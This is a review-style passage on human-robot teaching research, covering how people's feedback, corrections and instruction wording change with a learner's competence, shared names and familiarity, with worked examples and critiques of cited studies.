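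The researchers conclude that feedback is most useful in this task for fine-tuning behaviour that the teacher has already established by other means. This fits the shape game, but this task had no equivalent of level 6 to separate the effect of skill from the effect of time. The aircraft probably also did less in the first period that a teacher could judge. A teacher who responded to every action with a face throughout would produce the same rising figures if the aircraft acted more often later. The percentages also don't distinguish happy faces from frowning ones, so we can't tell whether the late feedback was mostly approval.

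Players in Sophie's Kitchen also sent rewards more often as training went on, even though they could not demonstrate or explain. Teachers may therefore give more feedback late in a lesson for several reasons, including that they have discovered it works.

### Smaller steps and louder repeats

People teaching Charlie, the treasure-hunting robot, gave more complex instructions after it followed earlier ones without mistakes, and simpler instructions after it got something wrong. Kaochar and colleagues saw this both when Charlie could reply with stock phrases and when it could not reply at all.

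For example, a teacher might start with "Scan the purple blocks until you find the treasure, then turn that block over." If Charlie goes to a green block, the teacher might switch to "Go forward", "Stop" and "Scan this one." (The wording is invented.) The first instruction contains a rule about purple blocks, a condition for stopping and a final goal, all of which are missing from the short ones. A learner that fails early may therefore stop receiving the information that would let it do the task alone.

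The pilot study had only five pairs, and Kaochar and colleagues don't explain how they judged complexity. Complicated instructions are also easier to get wrong. If the complexity of a teacher's instructions varied at random, failures would tend to follow the most complicated ones, and the next instruction would usually be simpler even if she ignored the failure. Teachers may well also simplify in response to failure, but the study can't show how much.

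Teachers also simplify when they decide that a learner is limited, whatever it has just done. Morrison and colleagues report that in a 2008 study by Dewayne Perry, people teaching the limited program Mable shifted towards programming in every transcript. The two teachers whose Charlie could not reply taught in a similar style. These teachers seem to have been adjusting to what they thought the student could use.

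Failure brought more explanation in the shape game but simpler orders in the Charlie lessons, probably because teachers respond to what they think went wrong. In the shape game, the learner could obviously steer the robot, so a bad score suggested that he didn't know which objects were valuable. When Charlie went to the wrong block, the teacher had reason to suspect that it hadn't understood her words, and a longer explanation would have given it more to misunderstand.

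In *Human to Robot Demonstrations of Routine Home Tasks*, Alissandrakis and Miyake decided in advance when the robot would fail, so failure did not depend on how hard the instruction was. Eleven Japanese university students taught a humanoid robot called Wakamaru to lay a table, first in one style (Japanese or Western) and then in the other. They gave four demonstrations per style, usually of one utensil at a time. The robot said it understood the first, third and fourth. After the second, whatever the student had done, it tilted its head and apologised for not understanding.

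Every student tried again. Seven of the 11 blamed themselves for the misunderstanding, for example because they had spoken too quietly or held the object where the robot couldn't see it, so they repeated roughly the same demonstration in a louder and clearer voice. Those who had described the utensil's position relative to something else also made the reference more exact, for example by changing "on the right" to "on the right of Wakamaru". Instructions generally became more detailed, and only one student simplified them. Another put the utensil back, taught a different one and then returned to the first, and she did this in both styles.

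Unlike Charlie's teachers, these students could hardly simplify their lessons, because they were already teaching one small step at a time. They also couldn't tell from the robot's apology why it had failed. A robot that had put the fork in the wrong place would have shown them which part of the demonstration it had misunderstood.

One failure could also affect later instructions. In three of the 22 table settings, the student changed how they described locations after the apology, for example from "here" to a position relative to another object, and kept doing so for the remaining utensils even though the robot now understood everything. Three cases are very few, but they show why a learner has to interpret each instruction in light of the earlier conversation. It also shouldn't count a louder repeat as new evidence about what the teacher wants, because she is making the same request and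 speaking up only because she thinks the robot has trouble hearing.

### The same action, praised and then criticised

So far, teachers have changed the form or detail of what they say. They may also change their verdict on an identical action, depending on how the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues propose a formula for such policy-dependent feedback:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from s onward. The advantage, A, is Q(s, a) minus V(s). An action worth 5 earns +2 from the teacher if the learner averages 3 in that situation, and −1 if it averages 6.

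Suppose the owner of the charging robot values the kitchen at 1, the hallway at 5 and the living room at 7. She judges each night separately, so Q equals the value of the place.

| Where the robot usually charges | Its average | Feedback for kitchen | Feedback for hallway | Feedback for living room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen and hallway equally often | 3 | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| Always the hallway | 5 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
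| Hallway and living room equally often | 6 | −5 | −1 | +1 |
| Always the living room | 7 | −6 | −2 | 0 |

In the hallway column, praise gives way to criticism, although the owner's opinion of the hallway never changes. In the living room column, praise fades as the right choice becomes routine. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour analysts teach animal trainers to change their feedback in both of these ways, and to give more feedback for bigger changes in behaviour.

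A robot that assumes feedback has a fixed meaning can unlearn what it has been taught. Suppose it has received +2 for the hallway. It then tries the living room, receives +4 and stays there. The owner has nothing to add, so gives no feedback on the next two nights. If the robot counts silence as zero, its average for the living room falls to (4 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 1.3. That is less than its stored 2 for the hallway, so it goes back to the hallway. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER can unlearn behaviour on a physical robot because it doesn't allow for fading praise.

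MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero leaves the policy unchanged, so a robot that has settled in the living room stays there when the praise stops. COACH also divides each adjustment by how often the learner chooses the action, so that common actions don't have more influence just because the teacher has more chances to comment on them. They used COACH to train five behaviours on a wheeled robot.

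Other researchers had already noticed that people give less feedback as learning goes on. This could be because teachers praise the learner less as it improves, or because they get tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether the same action could receive opposite feedback, which tiredness alone wouldn't explain.

Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). The researchers told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed an example. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared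 the feedback for its first step.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback | What the advantage formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The difference between the first group and each of the others was significant (p < .01), so feedback depends on the learner's record. TAMER, SABL and Policy Shaping assume it doesn't, which is wrong, at least for this task.

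The results fit the exact formula less well. The alright dog always takes the detour, so it is doing no better or worse than usual and its feedback should be zero. Instead, it received the lowest average of the three, though the difference between the alright and good groups was not significant. People may have compared the dog partly with its own past and partly with the best route, which it was still missing. They may also have been annoyed that it had already ignored two rounds of feedback about the detour.

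People also reacted to improvement differently. The first group's median was +24 but its mean was only +9.8, so the less generous half must have averaged below zero. A reward learner built on the assumption that every teacher rewards progress would have misinterpreted feedback from many of these people.

The description of the experiment doesn't include the number of participants. The experiment also combined two sources of information, because people watched the dog and heard the researchers call it bad, alright or good. They used a slider, whereas speech could make the comparison explicit. For example, an owner could tell a robot about both its progress and its remaining error by saying "Better than the kitchen, but I'd still prefer the living room".

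### Do standards drift during a session?

The same problem arises in the running scores people give newer systems. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people who continuously scored a program while it learned three video games. Each person gave five minutes of feedback in a bowling game and ten minutes in each of two games that involved searching. Ji and Chen suspected that people reward the program for exploring at first but later expect it to head for the goal, so the same behaviour earns a high score early and a low one later.

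To check this, they used an image-recognition network to place similar stretches of play close together on a map, then coloured each point by its score. Neighbouring points often had very different colours, especially in the searching games. People therefore scored similar-looking behaviour inconsistently, but the map doesn't show when they gave each score. Drifting standards would produce this pattern, but so would inattention or a network that missed differences the person could see.

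Their remedy is to compare scores only with others from about the same time. They take ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and turn them into 45 pairwise comparisons. Two scores count as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the range. If someone becomes stricter over ten minutes, her scores from the first minute are never compared with those from the last. Programs trained this way did better than programs trained to predict the raw scores, as long as the feedback was of good quality.

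This helps if standards drift, but the improvement doesn't prove that they do, because comparisons can be easier to learn from for other reasons. The method also needs frequent numerical scores, such as ten comparable judgments in five seconds, which someone who speaks to a household robot twice an evening won't provide.

### When does silence mean approval?

A learner's past performance can also affect whether people step in at all. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines physical correction, in which a person takes hold of the robot's arm and guides it. The results are relevant to what a robot should conclude when nobody objects, a question that also arises with speech, but they aren't evidence about wording.

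Sixty people each watched a robot arm try 64 times to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and corrected it whenever they saw fit. The robot was programmed to succeed in 25% of trials for half of them and in 75% for the other half. When programmed to fail, it aimed for a hole of the wrong colour or missed the holes. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed a fixed plan and everyone received the full bonus.

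Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later than the less competent one, but found the opposite for two of the three styles of movement in the study. When the robot took the most direct route, for example, people stepped in with 14% of the path remaining for the competent robot and 5% for the less competent one. People also corrected the competent robot needlessly in 9.8% of the trials in which it would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the less competent one. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

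These two results partly overlap. A person can needlessly correct a movement only before it succeeds, so needless corrections are likely to come early. They made up roughly a quarter of all corrections to the competent robot and hardly any of those to the other. This would lower the competent robot's average time to intervention even if people reacted to real mistakes equally fast in both groups.

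*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, trained a model to predict when a person would step in for each target the robot might be meant to reach. The robot can then infer the most likely target from when the person actually steps in. Timing helped it guess the target as soon as a correction began, but added little once the correction was complete. The model's seven inputs all describe the current movement, such as its distance from the target, and don't include how often the robot has succeeded before. If people do intervene earlier on competent robots, the same timing should mean something different for a competent robot than for a less competent one.

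Missed corrections matter even more because many learners treat silence as approval. Wang and colleagues report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the less competent robot's planned failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's.

| Average per person | Robot that planned to succeed in 25% of trials | Robot that planned to succeed in 75% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures | 48 | 16 |
| Planned failures left uncorrected | 5.4 | 0.4 |
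| Planned successes | 16 | 48 |
| Planned successes left uncorrected | 15.7 | 43.3 |
| Share of uncorrected trials that were failures | 26% | 1% |

Wang and colleagues give very different figures for the last row, 4.1% for the less competent robot and 7.1% for the competent one. These don't follow from their other rates, and they reverse the order of the robots. Averaging the share person by person can't explain the 4.1%. The less competent robot planned three failures for every success, so if people missed 11.3% of its failures on average, the average share would be at least about 8.5%, however the misses were spread among them.

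The figures roughly fit if the two robots' labels were switched for both missed corrections and the share of uncorrected trials that were failures. People would then have missed 11.3% of the competent robot's failures and 2.8% of the other's. About 4% of the competent robot's uncorrected trials and 8% of the other's would have been failures, close to the published 4.1% and 7.1%. The number of corrections also fits the switched labels better. Participants corrected the less competent robot 1,411 times, compared with 1,287 expected from the published rates and 1,409 from the switched rates. They corrected the competent robot 539 times, compared with 608 expected from the published rates and 567 from the switched rates.

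This inference rests only on arithmetic with published averages, and the raw data would show whether it is right. If the labels were switched, people overlooked more failures by the competent robot, as the researchers had originally predicted, and there is much less support for the idea that people overlook a poor robot's mistakes. The results about early and needless corrections don't depend on these figures.

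On either reading, silence was less trustworthy for the robot that failed more often (26% against 1%, or about 7% against 4% over the whole session). Wang and colleagues instead advise that learners should be more cautious about silence when the robot is highly competent. That advice follows from the published figures of 4.1% and 7.1%, which are doubtful, so the advice is doubtful too.

Part of the reason is how often the robot fails, not how the person behaves. Suppose a person misses 5% of failures whatever the robot's record and never makes a needless correction. If the robot fails three times out of four, 13% of the person's silences will follow a failure. If it fails one time in four, fewer than 2% will. A robot that learns from silence therefore needs an estimate of how often it fails, which is hardest to get when it has just started in a new home.

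## How does phrasing change as the task and the partner become familiar?

An owner who has corrected her robot every evening for a month probably won't talk to it as she did on the first night. By then, she may be familiar with three things. She knows the task, including which remarks change the robot's behaviour. She knows this particular robot, and has noticed that it never understands "over there". She and the robot may also have agreed on words, so that "the nook" means the gap beside the bookcase. If she buys a second robot, she still knows the task, but she and the new robot have no agreed words. If she asks the old robot to water the plants, she knows the robot but has to learn how to teach the new task.

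The robot has probably improved over the month too, and a more competent learner gets different feedback however well the teacher knows it.

### How a description becomes a name

Most of the evidence about agreed words comes from repeated reference games, in which one person describes the same few things to another over several rounds. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of students on either side of a screen. Each student had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, which are silhouettes made from seven pieces and have no obvious names. One student, the director, described his cards in order so that the other, the matcher, could arrange hers the same way. They did this six times, with the cards in a new order each time.

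Directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the third round the description was "the person ice skating, with two arms", and from the fourth round on it was "the ice skater".

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that director used for the skater, including its position | 20 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
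| Figures placed after one description and an "okay" (all pairs) | 18% | 55% | 75% | 80% | 88% | 84% |
| Self-corrections (all pairs) | 85 | 30 | 20 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The last row shows that names explain only part of the drop. Some of the 41 words were false starts, which became rarer as people grew more fluent.

Directors also used fewer words as they worked through the cards within a round, partly because there were fewer cards left to mix up. In the first round, each card took on average 4.6 fewer words than the one before. In the sixth, the drop was only 0.4 words, although the cards ran out just as fast. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that pairs had by then stopped relying on which cards remained and were using descriptions they had already accepted. The drop was also smaller in proportion to the length of the descriptions, so it wasn't smaller only because later descriptions were already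 short. A straight-line estimate gives a fall from about 66 words to 16 in the first round, and from about 10 to 6 in the sixth.

Later studies found the same pattern. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair needed 54 words for a figure in the first round, 11 in the third and 4 in the sixth. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019), 83 pairs played the game online by typing to each other, and directors' messages again became shorter. The share of matchers who sent at least one message also fell, from 75% in the first round to 4% in the last.

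Hawkins and colleagues found that when people shortened a description, they tended to drop whole phrases at once rather than words at random. Between the first and last rounds, directors cut 94% of their pronouns but only 59% of their nouns. The words that survived were usually ones a director had used for only one figure. Different pairs settled on different names, so someone reading only the last round of a transcript might not know which figure a name referred to.

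The director also cut more words from the next description of a figure if the matcher had chosen correctly than if the choice had been wrong. The effect didn't carry over to whichever figure came next, so it wasn't just a general reaction to success or failure.

These results are about naming things and show little about praise or criticism. Hawkins and colleagues removed messages such as "good job" before counting, because they weren't part of the descriptions. People may well praise a familiar partner less, or in fewer words, but these counts don't measure that.

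### What exactly has become familiar?

A director in the sixth round knows the game, the partner and the names, so the drop from 41 words to 8 could come from any of these. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, separated the effect of knowing the names from that of knowing the game and the partner. Their 151 pairs played five rounds with ten tangrams, five of which came up in every round and five only once each. If familiarity with the game or the partner is enough to make people briefer, they should use fewer words for a tangram that first comes up in round five than for one that first comes up in round one.

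The estimates suggest that descriptions of tangrams that came up only once got just slightly shorter over time. Their downward slope was less than a fifth as steep as the slope for repeated tangrams, on the logarithmic scale that Ji and colleagues used. Most of the shortening was therefore specific to figures that the pair had already discussed.

A speaker who has described a figure four times could also be briefer because of practice with that figure, whoever is listening. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the listener. *Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences in the Production of Partner-Specific Referential Pacts* compares speakers who kept the same listener for the fifth and last round with speakers who got a new one. Neurotypical speakers kept the previous round's name for an average of 7.92 of 9 figures with the same listener and 5.23 with a new one. The gap was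 smaller for autistic speakers, who averaged 7.30 and 6.23.

Speakers had the same amount of practice in both cases, so the difference must come from the partner. But even with a stranger, they kept more than half of the names. A short, stable name in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the learner knows what it means, because the teacher may just be repeating it out of habit.

Experience as the speaker probably matters too. In *Two's company but six is a crowd* (Boyce, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), 390 people played in groups of two to six and took turns as the speaker. Speakers used about three fewer words per figure with each round. People who had already been the speaker used fewer words than first-timers, even after the researchers controlled for round and group size. Returning speakers may have become better at describing in general, or they may have reused names they had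 given the figures earlier. One group of four never found a name for one figure and described its geometry in every round, starting with the diamond on top, although nearly all the figures had one.

Descriptions can also get shorter when partners haven't agreed on terms. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had people describe 12 pictures of baskets. They paired people either with each other or with GPT-5.2, a model that can see images, run at its lowest reasoning setting. Counting only the content words that described baskets, human directors used about 37 fewer words each round with a human matcher and 32 fewer with the model. With a human, they reused more than half of the words from the previous round, and accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. With the model, they reused fewer words and accuracy didn't improve. One director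 kept trying new ways to describe a basket while the model brought back terms from earlier rounds. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a learner shouldn't take shorter messages as a sign that it has understood.

### Why instructions grew longer in a card game

In reference games, people say less as they gain experience. *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following* (Effenberger, Yan and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite in CerealBar, an online game where two players move around a landscape collecting sets of cards. The leader sees the whole landscape, plans the sets and types instructions. The follower sees only what is ahead and can't reply, but can take more steps per turn. Each completed set earns a point and extra turns.

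The researchers put 795 games in order of date and divided them into tenths. They counted tokens, which are words and punctuation marks.

| Average, unless stated otherwise | First tenth of games | Last tenth of games |
|---|---|---|
| Score per game | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Tokens per instruction | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| Total number of different words used | 752 | 1,070 |
| Instructions per card selected or deselected | 0.879 | 0.783 |
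| Tokens per card selected or deselected | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Follower's unnecessary steps per instruction | 3.67 | 2.36 |

Leaders increasingly put several tasks into one message, as in "turn around and go left and get the 1 green circle card". They tended to give fewer instructions per card when their instructions contained more conjunctions, such as "and". The growth in vocabulary is harder to interpret because higher scores earn extra turns, so the later games probably contained more text, and more text usually contains more different words.

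The contrast with reference games makes sense if the length of a message is split into two parts:

words per message = goals per message × words per goal

In the tangram game, the director describes one figure at a time, so once the matcher recognises "the ice skater", extra words take effort without helping. In CerealBar, the leader can add a second card to an instruction so that a skilled follower uses steps that might otherwise be wasted. The longer instruction therefore earns points if the follower can carry it out.

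People also had less need to invent names for the cards. "Green circle card" is clear from the first game, whereas a tangram is a strange shape that at first takes a whole sentence to describe. Effenberger and colleagues accordingly found no significant increase in private names.

The table gives about 1.14 cards per instruction at the start and 1.28 at the end. Multiplying these by the tokens per card gives 11.3 and 13.7 tokens per instruction, close to the measured lengths. About 60% of the increase comes from leaders fitting more cards into each instruction, which makes better use of the follower's turns, and the rest comes from saying slightly more about each card. Tokens per card rose to 11.8 before falling to 10.7, and Effenberger and colleagues compare this fall to the shortening in reference games. But leaders still used more words per card at the end than at the beginning.

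Players changed partners between games, so these leaders were becoming familiar with the game and its community of players (about 40 active in each tenth) more than with any one follower. Followers were also improving, so leaders may have written longer instructions because they had learned to plan, because followers could now handle them, or both.

The mix of players changed as well. Partway through, the organisers separated experienced players from beginners, and the analysis leaves out the beginners' later games. Even in the first tenth, instructions had more elaborate grammar in games that scored 16 points than in games that scored 1. Some of the apparent change could therefore come from weaker players dropping out of the data. Following the same leaders from their first game to their last would show how much each person's writing changed.

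Agreed names and bigger instructions can also develop together. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes a tower-building experiment by McCarthy and colleagues, in which an "architect" with a blueprint instructed a "builder" over 12 trials. Architects began with orders such as "place a red block on top of the blue block" and moved towards "build an arch", which is shorter but covers several blocks.

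### A program that starts with no language

In *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016), 100 people played with a program that, unlike a human partner, started with no vocabulary. Each player typed instructions for turning one arrangement of coloured blocks into another. The program returned a ranked list of possible results, and the player scrolled down to the one she had meant. Her choice moved the blocks and taught the program what her words meant. Players could use any language, and they typed 10,223 utterances in total.

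Many players made their English more consistent, shorter and more precise. "Remove the red ones" became "Remove red." One player stopped alternating between "remove" and "discard" and used only "remove". Another used "the" in each of the first 20 utterances and in none of the last 75. Five players invented their own languages, and one typed in Polish. Another 22 players never really taught the program anything. They typed things like "how are you" and finished mostly by scrolling, averaging 21.6 scrolls per utterance compared with 7.4 for everyone else.

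Wang and colleagues give examples of these changes but don't say how many players changed in each way. The examples suggest that consistency mattered more than brevity. One of the best players typed short commands like "rem cy pos 1" and averaged 3.01 scrolls, but two others did slightly better, at 2.78 and 2.72, with ordinary phrases such as "Remove the red block". The program used spaces to tell words apart, so a player who shortened commands by leaving out the spaces, as in "orangeonorangerightmost", averaged 14.15 scrolls.

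Consistent wording also suited a version of the program that used pragmatic inference. Suppose the program has learned that "remove red" removes red blocks, and then the player types "remove cyan". Both commands contain "remove", so a simple learner may remove the red blocks again. The pragmatic version infers that a player who wanted that would have typed "remove red", so "cyan" probably means something else. Pragmatic inference raised the share of correct first guesses from 48.6% to 52.8% for the ten most successful players, but only from 33.3% to 33.8% for all 100. It works only if the teacher doesn't mix synonyms such as "remove" and "discard".

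The game can't show why players changed their wording. They were getting used to the task while the program was learning their words, and shorter orders are less tiring to type. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the program's learning by giving some players a program that had already learned its language from someone else and would learn no more. If those players also dropped "the", the program's learning couldn't be the reason.

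### The same teachers over five sessions

Each experiment by Ji and by Zeng took place in a single sitting of roughly an hour or less. A household robot would need to learn over weeks, with nights and workdays between sessions. Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) came closer in *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, where 40 university students each taught a robot in five separate sessions. In each session, the student taught it the names of five new household objects and then asked it to find objects on a table.

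Half of the students taught a robot that forgot earlier lessons. It found 52% of the requested objects in the first session, 29% in the second and 26% in the fifth. The other half taught a robot that found between 53% and 55% throughout. These students became more familiar with a robot whose measured skill hardly changed, which is rare in this research.

Ayub and colleagues found no significant effect of session number on how many images students showed per object, how often they started a new round of teaching or how often they retaught an object the robot had got wrong. The result for images was close to significance (p = .056), so the study doesn't rule out a change. By the fifth session with the forgetful robot, students who had programmed robots before were showing it 11.5 images per object, compared with 3.1 for the others. The experienced students seem to have been trying to make up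 for the robot's failures, but the extra images didn't make it more accurate.

The study provides little evidence about phrasing because students taught through a tablet and supplied only the names of objects. The 40 students gave a red cup 14 different names, and the most common accounted for only 25% of those given. Ten students used the same name for at least two objects, such as "Cup" for a green cup, a red cup and a mug in successive sessions, which makes the name less precise for a robot over time.

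The design couldn't show whether names get shorter over time, because each session used new objects and students wrote the names on a sheet of paper to reuse later. Having the names written down helped them test the robot but discouraged them from shortening "Almost Empty Yellow Honey Jar" to "honey".

### Can familiarity be separated from competence?

Existing studies only partly separate the effect of the teacher's growing familiarity from the effect of the partner's improvement. The tangram experiments show that agreed names have an effect beyond general practice, and that people adjust to a new partner. But the matchers also made fewer mistakes over time, and each correct choice gave the director a reason to say less. In CerealBar and the block game, the teacher's experience and the learner's skill rose together. Ayub and colleagues held one robot's skill nearly steady but didn't record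 freely worded speech.

A study that combined their methods could separate most of these influences. Teachers would speak freely to a robot over several weeks, and a hidden operator would control how often it succeeded.

| Comparison | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Objects already discussed and new objects, with the same robot on the same day | Agreed words |
| The familiar robot and a new one of equal skill, with new objects | Knowing the learner |
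| Experienced teachers and beginners, each with a new robot and new objects | Knowing the task |
| Robots that improve, stay the same or get worse, over the same number of sessions | The learner's competence |

The new objects would have to look quite different from the old ones. Ji and colleagues also asked partners to describe tangrams they had never discussed with each other, before and after the game. Their descriptions became slightly more alike, and the more a new tangram looked like an old one, the closer people's wording stayed to the words they had used in the game. If the owner's second bookcase also has a gap beside it, she may call that a nook too, and the robot may understand her. The gap would then be a poor test of how she talks about something new.

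The researchers would also need to keep the praise and criticism that studies of naming usually remove, and to count words per goal as well as per message. Otherwise, a teacher who has moved from six small orders to "build an arch" would simply look less talkative.

A robot that learns what "the nook" means also becomes more competent, so its competence and its memory for the owner's words would still overlap. The operator could separate them by keeping the robot's success at charging constant while varying whether it remembers the owner's words. If she goes back to "the gap beside the bookcase" only with the robot that forgets, the reason must be its memory for her words rather than its success at charging.

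## What do people leave unsaid or get wrong?

An owner can say less when she and the robot share a name for a place, such as "the nook." Even without agreed names, people leave things out because they expect the listener to work out the rest from the scene or from common sense. They also say some things that are wrong.

### How much of a task do people put into words?

Xu and Wu measured what 50 people left out of the 750 instructions they wrote for 15 tasks demonstrated on video. The writers were college students with no experience operating robots, and they had to work out from each video what the robot's user wanted, such as a banana in a bowl or the toys cleared up. Xu and Wu had them address a person because people may become unusually literal and explicit when they address a robot.

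The researchers divided each task into events. In an event, the robot does something to one object, and each event has three components: the action, the object and the destination (or the state the object should end up in). They used three measures:

- Coverage is the share of components that the instruction mentions in any form.
- Groundedness is the share that it names directly, so that the listener doesn't need the scene or the context to identify them.
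- Decomposition is the number of steps that the instruction spells out separately, divided by the number of events.

Suppose someone wants a banana, an apple and an orange in a bowl, and says "Put the fruit away." The task has three events, each with an action, an object and a destination, which makes nine components. "Put" gives the action for all three events. "The fruit" covers all three objects, but the listener has to look at the table to know which ones it means. The sentence doesn't mention the bowl. Coverage is therefore 6/9, or 0.67, and groundedness is 3/9, or 0.33. Decomposition is 1/3, or 0.33, because one phrase describes three steps. A speaker could score 1 on every measure by naming the action, the piece of fruit and the bowl for each step, but few people do this.

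| Average per instruction | One event | Two events | Three or more events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 9.1 | 12.7 | 15.8 |
| Coverage | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Groundedness | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Decomposition | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

In the longest tasks, people named 27% of the components directly, left out 26%, and referred to the other 47% indirectly, with phrases like "the fruit" that the listener had to work out. In one-event tasks, indirect references made up only 6%. People therefore shortened their instructions more by referring to components indirectly than by leaving them out.

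Part of the fall in the decomposition score comes from how it is calculated. A single phrase for the whole task scores 1 if there is one event, 0.5 if there are two and 0.2 if there are five, so the average would drop even if people always used a single phrase. With two events, the only possible scores are 0.5 and 1, so an average of 0.66 means that about a third of the instructions gave both steps separately.

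### When do people list the steps?

Xu and Wu also classified each instruction in three ways. Its content could be an action, an outcome or an intent. It could refer to objects and places directly, in a way that depends on the scene, or not at all. An instruction that covered several events could list them, group them under one verb, or describe them collectively. This scheme covered 96.7% of the instructions. Most of the exceptions relied on something said earlier, as in "do the same with the rest".

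For tasks with one event, 82% of instructions stated an action. When a simple rule covered all the events, such as sorting food by colour, 58% stated the outcome and 57% described the events collectively. When the task had an obvious purpose, such as clearing up, 55% stated only the intent. People listed the steps most often (63%) when neither a rule nor a purpose could replace the list.

This suggests that people shorten an instruction when the task makes that easy, not just because the instruction is long. But all three tasks without a rule or purpose involved the same banana and Rubik's cube, so people may have listed the steps because there were so few objects. A task with six unrelated objects would distinguish between the two explanations.

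### What do the omissions cost a robot?

Xu and Wu tested how well π0.5, a vision-language-action model, handles such instructions on 120 simulated tasks. It succeeded in 38.0% of attempts when the instruction listed every step and named every action, object and destination. They then changed one thing at a time.

| Change to the instruction | Example | Success lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
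| States the outcome, not the action | "The banana should be in the bowl." | 4.5 |
| States only the intent | "I need room on this table." | 15.2 |
| Refers in a way that depends on the scene | "Put the banana in the bowl on the left." | 2.8 |
| Leaves the reference out | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away." | 11.1 |
| Groups steps under one verb | "Put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" | 7.6 |
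| Describes the steps collectively | "Put all the fruit in the bowl." | 10.4 |

The example of a missing reference leaves out only the destination, but the test sentences also left out the objects, so the 11.1-point drop comes from omitting both.

The last two rows cover only tasks with several events, where the robot succeeded just 23.5% of the time even with full instructions. Relative to that rate, its success fell by about 44% when the instructions described the events collectively and by 40% when they stated only the intent. The 44% is approximate because the researchers tested collective descriptions on 50 of the 56 such tasks. People described events collectively in most instructions for tasks with a rule or a purpose, so the wording they found natural was among the hardest for the robot to follow.

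A language model wrote the test sentences to fit the classification, so the robot didn't hear the participants' own sentences. Twenty other people tried to tell the model's sentences from human ones and were right 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the sentences were at least believable. More importantly, the robot still succeeded in 18.8% of attempts, half its best rate, when the instruction gave an intent but named no action, object or destination. In some scenes it may have just done the obvious thing, so a success doesn't prove that it understood the request.

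Even complete instructions worked better in small pieces. Another model, π0-FAST, succeeded in 8.2% of multi-event tasks when given all the steps at once and in 19.5% when given them one at a time. The people who gave Charlie simpler orders after a mistake may have been doing the right thing for a robot like this.

### Does the same apply to feedback?

These percentages come from task requests, so they don't carry over to feedback, which can leave out even more. "Great job", for example, names no action, object or destination. Feedback can also leave out whether the speaker is pleased, so the learner has to infer it.

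The habit of summarising probably carries over. If a robot puts six cups in the wrong cupboard, its owner is unlikely to correct it cup by cup. She may say "The cups don't go there" and leave the robot to work out which cups she means and where they belong.

The effects may be quite different for a reward learner, though. "I want the objects sorted by color" is hard to carry out because the robot has to plan every movement itself, but it still applies when the objects change, like the descriptions in the mushroom experiment. The 15.2 points lost by stating only an intent reflect how hard it was for π0.5 to act on the sentence. A reward learner might learn more from that sentence than from a full list of where to put the current objects.

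People in the study left out about a quarter of the components of the longer tasks, even though the tasks couldn't be done without them. A reward learner therefore shouldn't assume that something is unimportant because a person didn't mention it.

### Omissions that people don't notice

Some omissions are deliberate, because stating the obvious wastes the listener's time. Gil (2015), in *Human Tutorial Instruction in the Raw*, reviews research on how people explain procedures and finds many omissions that look accidental. One study she cites found that half the instructions didn't say where the procedure should take place. Another review found that up to a third of the cues a person needs to do a task can be missing from the instruction.

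People are especially careless about conditions. They say what to do if a test succeeds but forget to cover what happens if it fails. For example, the instruction "Wet hair, apply shampoo, rinse, and repeat" has no stopping point. People also use logical words loosely. Someone who asks for customers in "California and Nevada" wants customers from either state, but a literal program would look for customers in both.

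A listener with common sense can repair these examples. It is harder to recover something the teacher knows from practice and has never put into words. An owner who always tilts a sticky drawer upwards as she pulls may not realise she does it, and the robot can't infer the tilt from "Open the drawer."

Corrections often leave out when they apply. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) corrected robots with sentences such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turned each sentence into a brief push in the stated direction, which the system added to the robot's own movements. These corrections show what can happen when a learner reuses a remark, but they are not evidence of how ordinary users speak, because the researchers wrote them.

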